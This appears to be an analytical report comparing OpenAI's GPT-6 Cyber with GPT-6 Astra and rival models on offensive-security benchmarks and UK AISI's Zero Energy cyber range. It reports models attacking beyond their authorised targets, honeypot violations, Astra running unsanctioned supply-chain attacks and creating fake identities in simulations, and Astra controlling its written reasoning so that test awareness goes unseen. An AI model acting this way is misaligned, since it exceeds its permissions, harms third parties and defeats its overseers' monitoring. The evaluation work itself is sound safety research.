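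UK AISI, a public tester, also had trouble containing models. In July, it gave models internet access during a cyber-range test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reported that UK AISI later identified 19 cases in which models went beyond what it had authorised, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's model. UK AISI had named the networks that the models were allowed to attack, but hadn't specified how they could use the open internet. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Poor containment is therefore not limited to commercial testers, and Irregular's incidents are better evidence about its technical controls than about its loyalty to clients.

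The summer tests bear on FrontierCyber's central promise that Irregular knows and controls the starting position of every run, because the models in those tests had a resource that Irregular believed they lacked. However, OpenAI described those tests as capture-the-flag exercises in a simulated environment, whereas FrontierCyber uses real systems. Irregular also said it had added safeguards months before GPT-6 Cyber's results appeared. If a similar mistake did affect the later test, it could have raised or lowered both models' scores, but it would have put GPT-6 Cyber level with Astra only if it had helped Astra more.

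## Why do OpenAI's own tests show GPT-6 Cyber ahead of Astra?

GPT-6 Cyber scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on seven security tests run by OpenAI, although Irregular found the two models about level. Six of the gaps are between 1.6 and 8.3 percentage points. The seventh is much larger because Astra refused to do the work.

Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a post on a Korean machine-learning forum, set the charts in OpenAI's announcement beside the figures in its system card:

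| Test | What the model must do | Astra, standard safeguards | Astra, reduced refusals | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitGym, hardened | The same, with common defences switched on | – | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Attack a remote application through a known flaw | 0% | 0% | 94.7% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's version | Exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser | 0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
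| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without their source code | 0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | – | 85.4% | 87.0% |

OpenAI labels the version with reduced refusals "GPT-6 Astra (Daybreak Blue)", but Park notes that customers need Red approval to switch it on. OpenAI doesn't state which version of Astra it tested on the hardened ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro. Park assumed it was the one with reduced refusals, because other Astra scores in the same system card match that version.

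OpenAI's headline claim was that GPT-6 Cyber improved on GPT-5.6 Cyber's ExploitGym score by 51%. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. Astra with reduced refusals scored 10.3 points higher, and GPT-6 Cyber added another 6.1. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new general-purpose model, before OpenAI gave it any extra security training.

### What does ExploitGym measure?

ExploitGym is an outside benchmark, but OpenAI produced these scores itself. The University of California, Berkeley directed the project, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) credits the academic members of the team with the design and method. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also co-authors. The companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped to run some of the experiments.

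The benchmark has 898 tasks, all based on real flaws. Ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, account for 520 of the tasks, V8 (the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code) for 185, and the Linux kernel for 193.

In each task, the model gets the program, its source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the developers' fix, which would reveal the cause. The triggering input might only crash the program. The model has to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker shouldn't have.

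To succeed, the model must recover a hidden flag, as in FrontierCyber. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The attempt fails if the tested model used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit.

FrontierCyber has no intended flaw, so any route to the goal within the rules counts. This difference could favour GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym. Park reports that OpenAI trained the model to respect limits on its actions as well as to hack, and a model that sticks to the assigned flaw would lose fewer points to ExploitGym's second check. This explanation is conjecture, because no published figure shows how many points Astra lost to that check.

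Testers can also switch on standard defences, such as shuffling where a program keeps things in memory so that an attacker can't predict their location. Both OpenAI models scored lower with these defences on, but GPT-6 Cyber's lead grew slightly, from 6.1 points to 7.3, so its advantage on this kind of work doesn't depend on the defences being off.

The 6.1-point gap is probably too large to be luck if OpenAI ran all 898 tasks. Assuming the scores are independent samples, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, compared with half a standard error for the gap Irregular found. But GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 898, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or left some tasks out. Either would change the calculation.

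### How much of the gap comes from refusals?

A test score combines skill with willingness. Skill is how often a model succeeds when it tries, and willingness is how often it tries:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

RemoteExploitBench shows how misleading the combined score can be. OpenAI sets up applications such as GitLab and Jenkins, which programmers use to store and build code, in a controlled environment. Each has a known flaw that the model must exploit from another machine. GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them, even with its refusals reduced.

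Astra scored zero because it did not attempt the test, so the score does not measure its skill. When UK AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, it found that the model could break into a simulated network without human help, which is good evidence that Astra can do this kind of work.

GPT-6 Cyber's score of 94.7% is also imprecise. Park reports that the model failed only one task, where it couldn't get its exploit to work remotely. If each task counted once, that means there were only 19 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 74% to nearly 100%.

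RemoteExploitBench requires the attack to succeed, so this 95% is a different measure from the 95% of advanced security requests that GPT-5.6 Cyber answered in OpenAI's earlier test.

A model can still refuse requests after OpenAI has reduced its refusals, because it learned to refuse some requests in training. OpenAI can switch off safeguards that are separate from the model for a customer, such as filters that scan and block requests, but the trained refusals remain. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

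Astra's remaining refusals could also explain some of the smaller gaps. If the two models were equally skilled and GPT-6 Cyber attempted every task, Astra would score 42.4% on ExploitGym instead of 48.5% if it refused about one task in eight. Under the same assumptions, refusing about one task in five would explain the gaps on the hardened version and the web penetration test, and refusing one in fifty would explain the gap on SEC-Bench Pro.

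According to Park, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, which suggests that refusals don't fully explain the lead. If OpenAI excluded every task Astra refused, the remaining gaps reflect skill. But if it only tested the version of Astra with reduced refusals, some refusals may still be affecting the scores. Astra's refusal rate on each test would show whether they are.

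### Did Irregular test Astra with its safeguards on?

Irregular almost certainly tested Astra with its safeguards reduced or off, but neither company has stated the setting. Irregular's September assessment of Astra omits it, and Park found no access setting for Astra's FrontierCyber score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Cyber.

Astra's results are the best evidence that its safeguards were reduced in outside tests. With standard safeguards, it scored zero on four of the five OpenAI tests that list a score for that setting. But in Irregular's September assessment, it succeeded in every attempt at the short exercises on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It also found a new flaw in a widely used database and built a working exploit for it. Astra could hardly have done this if it had been refusing most offensive work. Its success rate on FrontierCyber was similar in the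 later comparison with GPT-6 Cyber, so its safeguards were probably reduced there too.

Irregular's earlier practice fits this explanation. In its August statement on incidents in outside tests, OpenAI wrote that Irregular and UK AISI had been using "reduced-safeguard configurations". That was before Astra's release, so it shows only what was normal for such tests.

Irregular may even have tested a less restricted version of Astra than Daybreak customers get. The database exploit would work for an attacker with network access to the server, so it resembles the remote attacks Astra refused in OpenAI's test. The wording of the task could also explain the difference, since a model may refuse a request worded one way and accept it worded another.

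If Astra rarely or never refused in Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber came closer than RemoteExploitBench to comparing skill alone. Irregular's results would then have no equivalent to the largest gap in OpenAI's.

### Why didn't the smaller gaps appear in Irregular's test?

One possible reason is that ExploitGym supplies the flaw, while FrontierCyber usually requires the model to find one. Irregular points out that even after a model finds a flaw, the faulty code may not run on the system under attack, or the attacker may have no way to send anything to it. A model that is better at building exploits can't use that skill until it finds a flaw it can reach.

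A test of OpenAI's previous security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, offers some support for this. The model did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI had them search a collection of code for flaws, prove that the flaws were real and write reports. OpenAI attributed the gap to GPT-5.6 Cyber's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The result shows that a specialised model can fall behind on open-ended work, though not necessarily because it is worse at finding flaws.

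But different jobs can't easily explain the whole disagreement. GPT-6 Cyber also led on OpenAI's two tests of finding flaws, by 1.6 points on SEC-Bench Pro and 8.3 on the web penetration test. And suppose that solving a FrontierCyber challenge means finding a flaw and then exploiting it. If the models were equally good at finding flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber was better at exploiting them by the same ratio as on ExploitGym, it should have solved:

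96 × 48.5 / 42.4 ≈ 110 challenges

It solved 90. Either it was worse at finding flaws in these systems, or its advantage on ExploitGym didn't extend to them, or the result was due to chance.

Luck could account for much of the shortfall. A difference of twenty challenges is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. Irregular's test could also have missed three of OpenAI's seven gaps because they are so small. The confidence interval for Irregular's result allowed GPT-6 Cyber a lead of up to 5.6 points, which is larger than its leads on SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench and SRE-Bench. Its lead on ExploitGym is just outside that range. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

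The harness and budget might matter too. The original ExploitGym study limited each attempt to two hours. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model and the strongest in that study, solved 157 tasks (17%). Its failed attempts lasted about 112 minutes on average, based on the times Wang and colleagues report, so many of them probably ran out of time. If OpenAI allowed more time, the scores it reported would be higher than under the original limit. A longer limit would help GPT-6 Cyber in particular if it is better at long tasks, as Irregular found.

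OpenAI may also have run the two models at different times. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym at its September launch, and the same figure appeared in November. A second run would probably have produced a slightly different number, so OpenAI seems to have reused the old one. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI improved the harness in those two months, but if it did, only GPT-6 Cyber would have benefited.

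### Does GPT-6 Cyber stay within its permission?

OpenAI measures this with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which it based on the Hugging Face break-in. A honeypot is a decoy that security teams set up to see who attacks it. In the test, OpenAI gives models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they go beyond their assigned targets. A model could make progress by attacking a service it has no permission to touch.

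GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when customers use the model. The rate was 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and zero for GPT-6 Astra. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate was also zero.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Cyber is too large to be chance, but the difference between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra could be. A rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,400, so it could come from a single bad run. If OpenAI ran Astra 1,400 times and saw no violations, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. For the same reason, the fall from 0.07% to zero is very weak evidence that the safety instructions work.

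Refusals may also have helped keep Astra's rate of attacking the wrong target at zero, because a model that refuses a task doesn't attack any target.

The 0.07% figure doesn't show what the model did in those runs, which matters more than the percentage. Sending one stray request to a neighbouring service and stopping would be much less worrying than breaking in and taking data. Security teams planning to run GPT-6 Cyber near live systems would need to know which it did.

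OpenAI is also concerned that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, such as remarks about how someone will grade the work. But it found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there, so Astra could recognise a test without its reasoning showing it. GPT-6 Cyber is built from Astra and may have the same ability.

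Astra scored zero on the honeypot, but it didn't always stay within bounds in other tests. Socket highlighted outside evaluations, also described in Astra's system card, in which the model attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities.

### Does the extra training add skill or willingness?

GPT-6 Cyber is both more capable and more willing than Astra, but the evidence for willingness is much stronger. GPT-6 Cyber carries out remote attacks that Astra refuses even for customers with Red approval. Astra's refusal rate was 100% and GPT-6 Cyber's success rate was 94.7%, a difference that luck or a different harness could not plausibly explain.

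GPT-6 Cyber is probably slightly more skilled than Astra. It led on all six of OpenAI's other security tests, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally skilled and equally willing to do the tasks. But Astra's remaining refusals could explain some of those leads, and all six results come from OpenAI, which sells the model. In Irregular's test, the only direct comparison by an outsider, GPT-6 Cyber had no overall advantage but did better on long tasks.

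The security training doesn't seem to have made GPT-6 Cyber much worse at other tasks. On ExpertSWE, a test of long programming jobs unrelated to security, it scored 82.95% and Astra scored 83.24%.

GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $100 per million that it writes, twice as much as Astra. For a Red customer whose work Astra already accepts, a few extra points on OpenAI's tests may not justify the price. A customer that needs to test its own servers with remote attacks has a stronger reason to pay, because Astra may refuse the job.

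## Have other outside testers measured GPT-6 Cyber or Astra?

As of early December 2026, Irregular appears to be the only outside tester with a public result for GPT-6 Cyber. There is more outside evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI built Cyber from. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had Astra attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Astra broke in on every run that finished.

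### Has anyone else tested GPT-6 Cyber?

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, seems to have published a result for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's "embedded assessors", outside groups that the company gives closer access to its models, don't seem to have published one either.

No security company that uses GPT-6 Cyber appears to have published a score and the method behind it, though some have probably compared it with their other tools. The counts of Firefox flaws and Linux exploits came from OpenAI and don't show how another model would have done on the same job. The one outside comparison found no overall gain over Astra, although OpenAI calls GPT-6 Cyber "a major leap in security research".

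Less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, UK AISI spent four days, 10 to 13 November, testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that customers could not yet use. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), doesn't list GPT-6 Cyber. It lists only the two Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

One possible reason is that UK AISI had less to gain from testing GPT-6 Cyber. The model's clearest difference from Astra is that it refuses less, and UK AISI can already test Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled.

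### How did UK AISI build Zero Energy?

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the computer systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

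The builders tried to secure the network through threat modelling, which means listing the ways an attacker might get in and planning a defence against each. Experts then reviewed the design for weaknesses.

UK AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure beforehand that it could be solved. The same is true of Irregular's test, FrontierCyber.

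### What were the results?

Both Astra models solved the range every time they finished a run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut it short. The quickest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that figure, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

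Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage wrongly compared the model's five hours with the five months people had spent building the range's network, rather than attacking it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their success rates don't show which is better. Because there were so few runs, the true rates could also be lower than 100%. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

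The models did differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as the older model's and cost 61% less. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The exact speed ratio is uncertain because run times varied widely and each median comes from at most 12 runs.

The time limit can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra's median time to success was 42.6 hours, so six or more of its 11 successes took at least that long. If UK AISI had stopped every run after one day, GPT-6 Astra would have solved the range five times at most and looked much weaker than its successor. UK AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget or different instructions.

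UK AISI also found that the Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published methods or download ready-made tools during the run.

UK AISI had expected the range to last, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time the institute used it. An AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), says the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

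### How realistic were the conditions?

UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with Astra. OpenAI told the Guardian it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk security help than the version UK AISI tested. The results are more relevant to approved security customers, who get versions that refuse less, though OpenAI still monitors their use.

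The test network had automatic security controls, but no team to notice an intruder and respond. A real security team might have many chances to spot an attack that lasts 15 or 40 hours. The test therefore can't show whether Astra could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to search, or harder, because there are fewer weak points and no employees to trick into giving up a password.

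The most serious problem was that the set-up gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold inside.

Zero Energy therefore shows what Astra can do after someone else has got in, or after an employee has opened a malicious attachment, but not whether Astra can get into a well-defended company from outside. Being able to go further after a break-in is still a serious ability, because access to one machine is usually of little use to an attacker who can't reach others.

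The foothold doesn't make the success trivial either, since GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access and still failed every time. UK AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range, with one test starting outside the network and another starting from a foothold.

### Why does Astra fail on Irregular's hardened targets?

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy on every completed run, but Irregular found that the model couldn't break into any fully hardened target. Both findings can be true because "hardened" means different things in the two tests.

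Irregular's FrontierCyber mostly tests a model's ability to hack a particular product, such as a phone or a database. The toughest products have had years of attention from their makers and security researchers, and often have several layers of defence. For example, the browser flaw that Astra exploited in Irregular's test would not have been enough by itself if the browser's sandbox had been switched on.

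Zero Energy is a network of many parts. Even if each part is well protected, an attacker can exploit weaknesses in how they work together, such as an account with more permissions than it needs or a machine that accepts requests from another with too few checks. An attacker who can't break through the strongest defence may also find a part that someone forgot to secure.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of routes can matter. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through any one route. Against a product with a single route, the attacker succeeds one time in ten. Against a network with 30 separate routes, the chance that at least one works is:

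1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The routes into a real network aren't independent, and an attack usually needs several steps to work in a row, which lowers the odds of success. But a model that is poor at breaking the strongest products can still be very good at getting through a network that contains them.

The percentages also measure different things, because Astra's 100% comes from attacking one network 11 times and its 33% on FrontierCyber comes from 288 different challenges. If UK AISI had built 20 secure networks, Astra might have failed on some of them.

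In September, Irregular also found Astra strong at network attacks, in both short exercises and longer scenarios. Of the two testers, only Irregular reported the weakness against hardened products.

The difference matters because a model can earn OpenAI's "Critical" rating through either exploits for many hardened systems or a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Irregular's tests are mainly relevant to the first. Zero Energy is relevant to the second, and UK AISI says that its results support the rating on that ground.

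That is much better evidence for the rating than OpenAI had in August, when it said only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. But the set-up mistake weakens the evidence, because an end-to-end attack includes gaining access, and the models started with part of that work already done.

### How much harder is Zero Energy than The Last Ones?

UK AISI's best-known earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four sections, with a planted 32-step route through them. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route.

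Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the whole attack, in April 2026. UK AISI reported that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, The Decoder reported. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. That difference is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

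Zero Energy is harder partly because it has stronger security controls and because a model can't assume that somebody planted a route. Even so, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about five months after Mythos Preview's first success, solved it on every completed run.

UK AISI says it can't quantify the difference in difficulty. The foothold makes this even harder, because the models might have done worse from the starting point UK AISI intended. The scoring also differs. On The Last Ones, testers can compare two models that both fail by counting how many of the 32 steps each completed. Zero Energy had no planted route, so there was no ready-made list of steps to count.

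Results from the two ranges also don't show that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic, because UK AISI hasn't published a Zero Energy result for any Claude model. It expects to test other companies' models on that range.

The cyber range The Last Ones does help explain why GPT-6 Cyber may have gained so little from its extra training. After GPT-5.5 finished the range, UK AISI concluded that the hacking ability it had first seen in Mythos Preview came from broader improvements in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. If most hacking ability comes from these general skills, a model will have most of what it needs before any security training, so that training will add less.

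### What does Zero Energy suggest about GPT-6 Cyber?

GPT-6 Cyber would probably solve Zero Energy under the same conditions. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra, which solved the range in all 11 attempts. Irregular found that the two models performed about equally overall but that GPT-6 Cyber was better at long, multi-step tasks, and Zero Energy is a task of that kind.

This is still a prediction about a model that UK AISI has not reported testing. Extra training can weaken some skills while it improves others. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its assigned limits. A cautious model might have avoided the internal systems that UK AISI exposed by mistake, which would lower its score even if it were no worse at hacking.

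Astra already has a perfect score, so even a perfect score for GPT-6 Cyber wouldn't show that it is the better model. UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that always passes may be capable of much more. To rank the two models, the institute would have to compare their times and costs, or build a harder range.

GPT-6 Cyber could easily cost more per success than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI charges twice as much for it. If UK AISI based its estimates on list prices, and GPT-6 Cyber read and wrote as much text as GPT-6 Astra did, a typical success would cost about $858 instead of $429. GPT-6 Cyber would have to use half as much text as GPT-6 Astra to match its cost, and about a fifth as much to match GPT-6.2 Astra's $168.

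GPT-6.2 Astra's results are weaker evidence about GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built and released earlier. They suggest that GPT-6 Cyber may already be worse at attacking networks than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest general-purpose model. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra, while Irregular found no such gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Testing GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same range would show which is better.

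### Did Astra attack anything without permission?

UK AISI also used simulations, which touched no real systems, to study whether GPT-6 Astra would attack people it had not been told to attack. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code reaches its victims through software they already trust.

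UK AISI calls these attacks "unsanctioned" and found them more often with Astra than with earlier OpenAI models. The 29.2% figure measures Astra's conduct in UK AISI's simulations, not its skill, and the rate in ordinary jobs could be different.

The result is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's own test of whether its models stay within bounds. Astra never attacked a forbidden service in that test, but when UK AISI put it in a different situation, it overstepped in more than a quarter of the simulations.

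GPT-6 Cyber may behave better, because OpenAI trained it specifically to keep to its targets. But Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not predict its behaviour in UK AISI's simulations, so GPT-6 Cyber's nearly perfect score is weak evidence of how it would behave there. No outside tester appears to have published better evidence.

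## How does GPT-6 Cyber compare with rival models at attacking systems?

No public test appears to have compared GPT-6 Cyber with another company's model under the same conditions, so there is no direct evidence of which is better at attacking systems. Most of the indirect evidence comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular found about level with GPT-6 Cyber. This evidence suggests that by September OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, at long attacks. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Mythos, and either could have caught up.

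Irregular's scores of 5 November don't show how GPT-6 Cyber compares with rival models, because they compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which is also from OpenAI. Irregular's September assessment of Astra also compared it only with another OpenAI model. A Claude model's FrontierCyber score from another month wouldn't help much, because the test changes over time. Irregular also works with Anthropic, so it could presumably test both companies' models side by side if they agreed.

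### Who are the rivals?

Anthropic's Mythos models are the closest equivalent to GPT-6 Cyber. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic offers each numbered version as both Fable and Mythos. These are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

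OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber extra security training that Astra did not have. Mythos had no such extra training over Fable, so any difference between their scores on the same test comes from safeguards or luck. A tester with access only to Fable may therefore get a score far below what Mythos could achieve, just as Astra scored zero on several of OpenAI's tests when its standard safeguards were on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models warns that Fable's filters also block some harmless requests.

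The same document describes Mythos 5.1 as the strongest model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had released by then. It matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests, and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, on nearly all the cyber tests in the document, including ExploitGym. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better still at discovering vulnerabilities. All these results come from Anthropic and compare its models with each other.

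Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 "the world's most powerful model". This is a commentator's judgement of its overall ability, and the most capable model overall may not be the best at hacking.

Mythos 5.2 is cheaper per unit of text. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, while GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100. If the two succeeded equally often, GPT-6 Cyber would cost the same only if it used 40% as much text. No public test shows how much text each needs for the same attack.

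Much less outside evidence exists for Google's models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders in September, but Irregular's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, included only the older Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Irregular put GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are all several generations behind the models that companies now restrict, so the result is weak evidence of how Argon would compare with GPT-6 Cyber.

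GLM-5.2 is a different kind of rival, an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run it. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more recent open-weight model.

### What do Irregular's long attacks suggest?

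The most useful test for comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attacks. Irregular built it because, according to its paper *CyScenarioBench*, most older tests set isolated tasks, while in a real attack each step depends on earlier ones and the attacker is often unsure what to do next. Irregular was particularly concerned about models that could help an unskilled person complete a whole operation.

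In June, the suite had scores for models from three companies. They appear on jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises an article by the research group Epoch AI and describes the scores as comparable across companies. Each is the share of single attempts in which the model completed the whole scenario:

| Model | Company | Score in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
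| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 | OpenAI | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark leaders in a newsletter, also ranked Mythos 5 first, at 36.7%, which put Anthropic almost 11 points ahead of OpenAI in June. In September, Irregular reported an average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, about 22 points above Mythos 5.

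The June and September scores come from different runs, but the suite seems to have stayed about equally hard for OpenAI's models over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28% when the suite had 11 scenarios and 27% when Irregular tested it alongside Astra on ten. Irregular had also judged GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which fits GPT-5.5's 26% in June.

It may have changed more for Mythos 5. Suppose that Irregular tested it on 11 scenarios and later dropped one. If Mythos 5 had always solved that scenario, its average on the other ten would fall. If it had never solved it, the average would rise:

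(0.367 × 11 − 1) / 10 ≈ 30%

(0.367 × 11) / 10 ≈ 40%

Astra's 59% is well above both, so the loss of one scenario can't explain its lead. Larger changes to the suite could explain it, as could a bigger text budget or a better harness for Astra.

The small number of scenarios is a more serious limitation. In the worst case, where each model either always or never solves a given scenario, the standard error of the gap would be about 21 points if the two sets of scenarios were unrelated, nearly as large as the 22-point lead itself. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models faced many of the same scenarios. Even so, a different set of ten attacks could have produced a larger lead or a much smaller one.

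The older results also conflict. GPT-5.2 scored 0% in the June figures, but Irregular wrote in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that GPT-5.2 had performed better end to end on this suite than GLM-5.2, which solved nothing. Irregular may have given GPT-5.2 credit for getting further through each attack, used another version of the suite, or allowed more attempts, so scores on tests with the same name are not necessarily comparable.

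Astra was probably better than Mythos 5 at this kind of attack. GPT-6 Cyber probably was too, since Irregular found it more successful than Astra on long tasks. But the conclusion about GPT-6 Cyber depends on two inferences, and Mythos 5, a Claude model, was already five months old when GPT-6 Cyber came out.

Mythos 5.2 would have to score about 22 points more than Mythos 5 to match Astra. Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview by 7.5 points in about two months, and OpenAI gained 32 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A gain of 22 points is therefore possible, and Mythos 5.2 could be behind, level with or ahead of GPT-6 Cyber on these attacks.

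### Is GPT-6 Cyber almost three times as good as Mythos at building exploits?

The comparison on ExploitGym appears much simpler. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in OpenAI's tests. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the test's 898 flaws, or 17.5%, and in June Doroshenko still ranked it first among seven models. Taken at face value, these scores make GPT-6 Cyber 2.8 times as successful as Mythos Preview.

This comparison is invalid, partly because of the models chosen. Mythos Preview dates from April and GPT-6 Cyber from November, and Anthropic had released three newer versions of Mythos by 9 November. The ratio therefore reflects seven months of progress across the industry as well as any difference between the two companies.

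Different testers also ran the two models, and the academic study's two-hour limit probably held Mythos Preview back. Its failed attempts averaged about 112 minutes. If more than 27% of them had ended within the first 90 minutes, the average would have been below 112:

0.27 × 90 + 0.73 × 120 ≈ 112

At least 73% of the failed attempts were therefore still running after an hour and a half, and many must have hit the limit.

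To match GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, Mythos Preview would have needed about 436 successes, 279 more than it had, which means solving 38% of the 741 tasks it failed. More time might have let it solve some of them, but nobody knows how many, because a model still working after two hours may be close to an exploit or completely stuck. On Zero Energy, the British government's simulated network, Astra would have lost more than half of its successes under a one-day limit.

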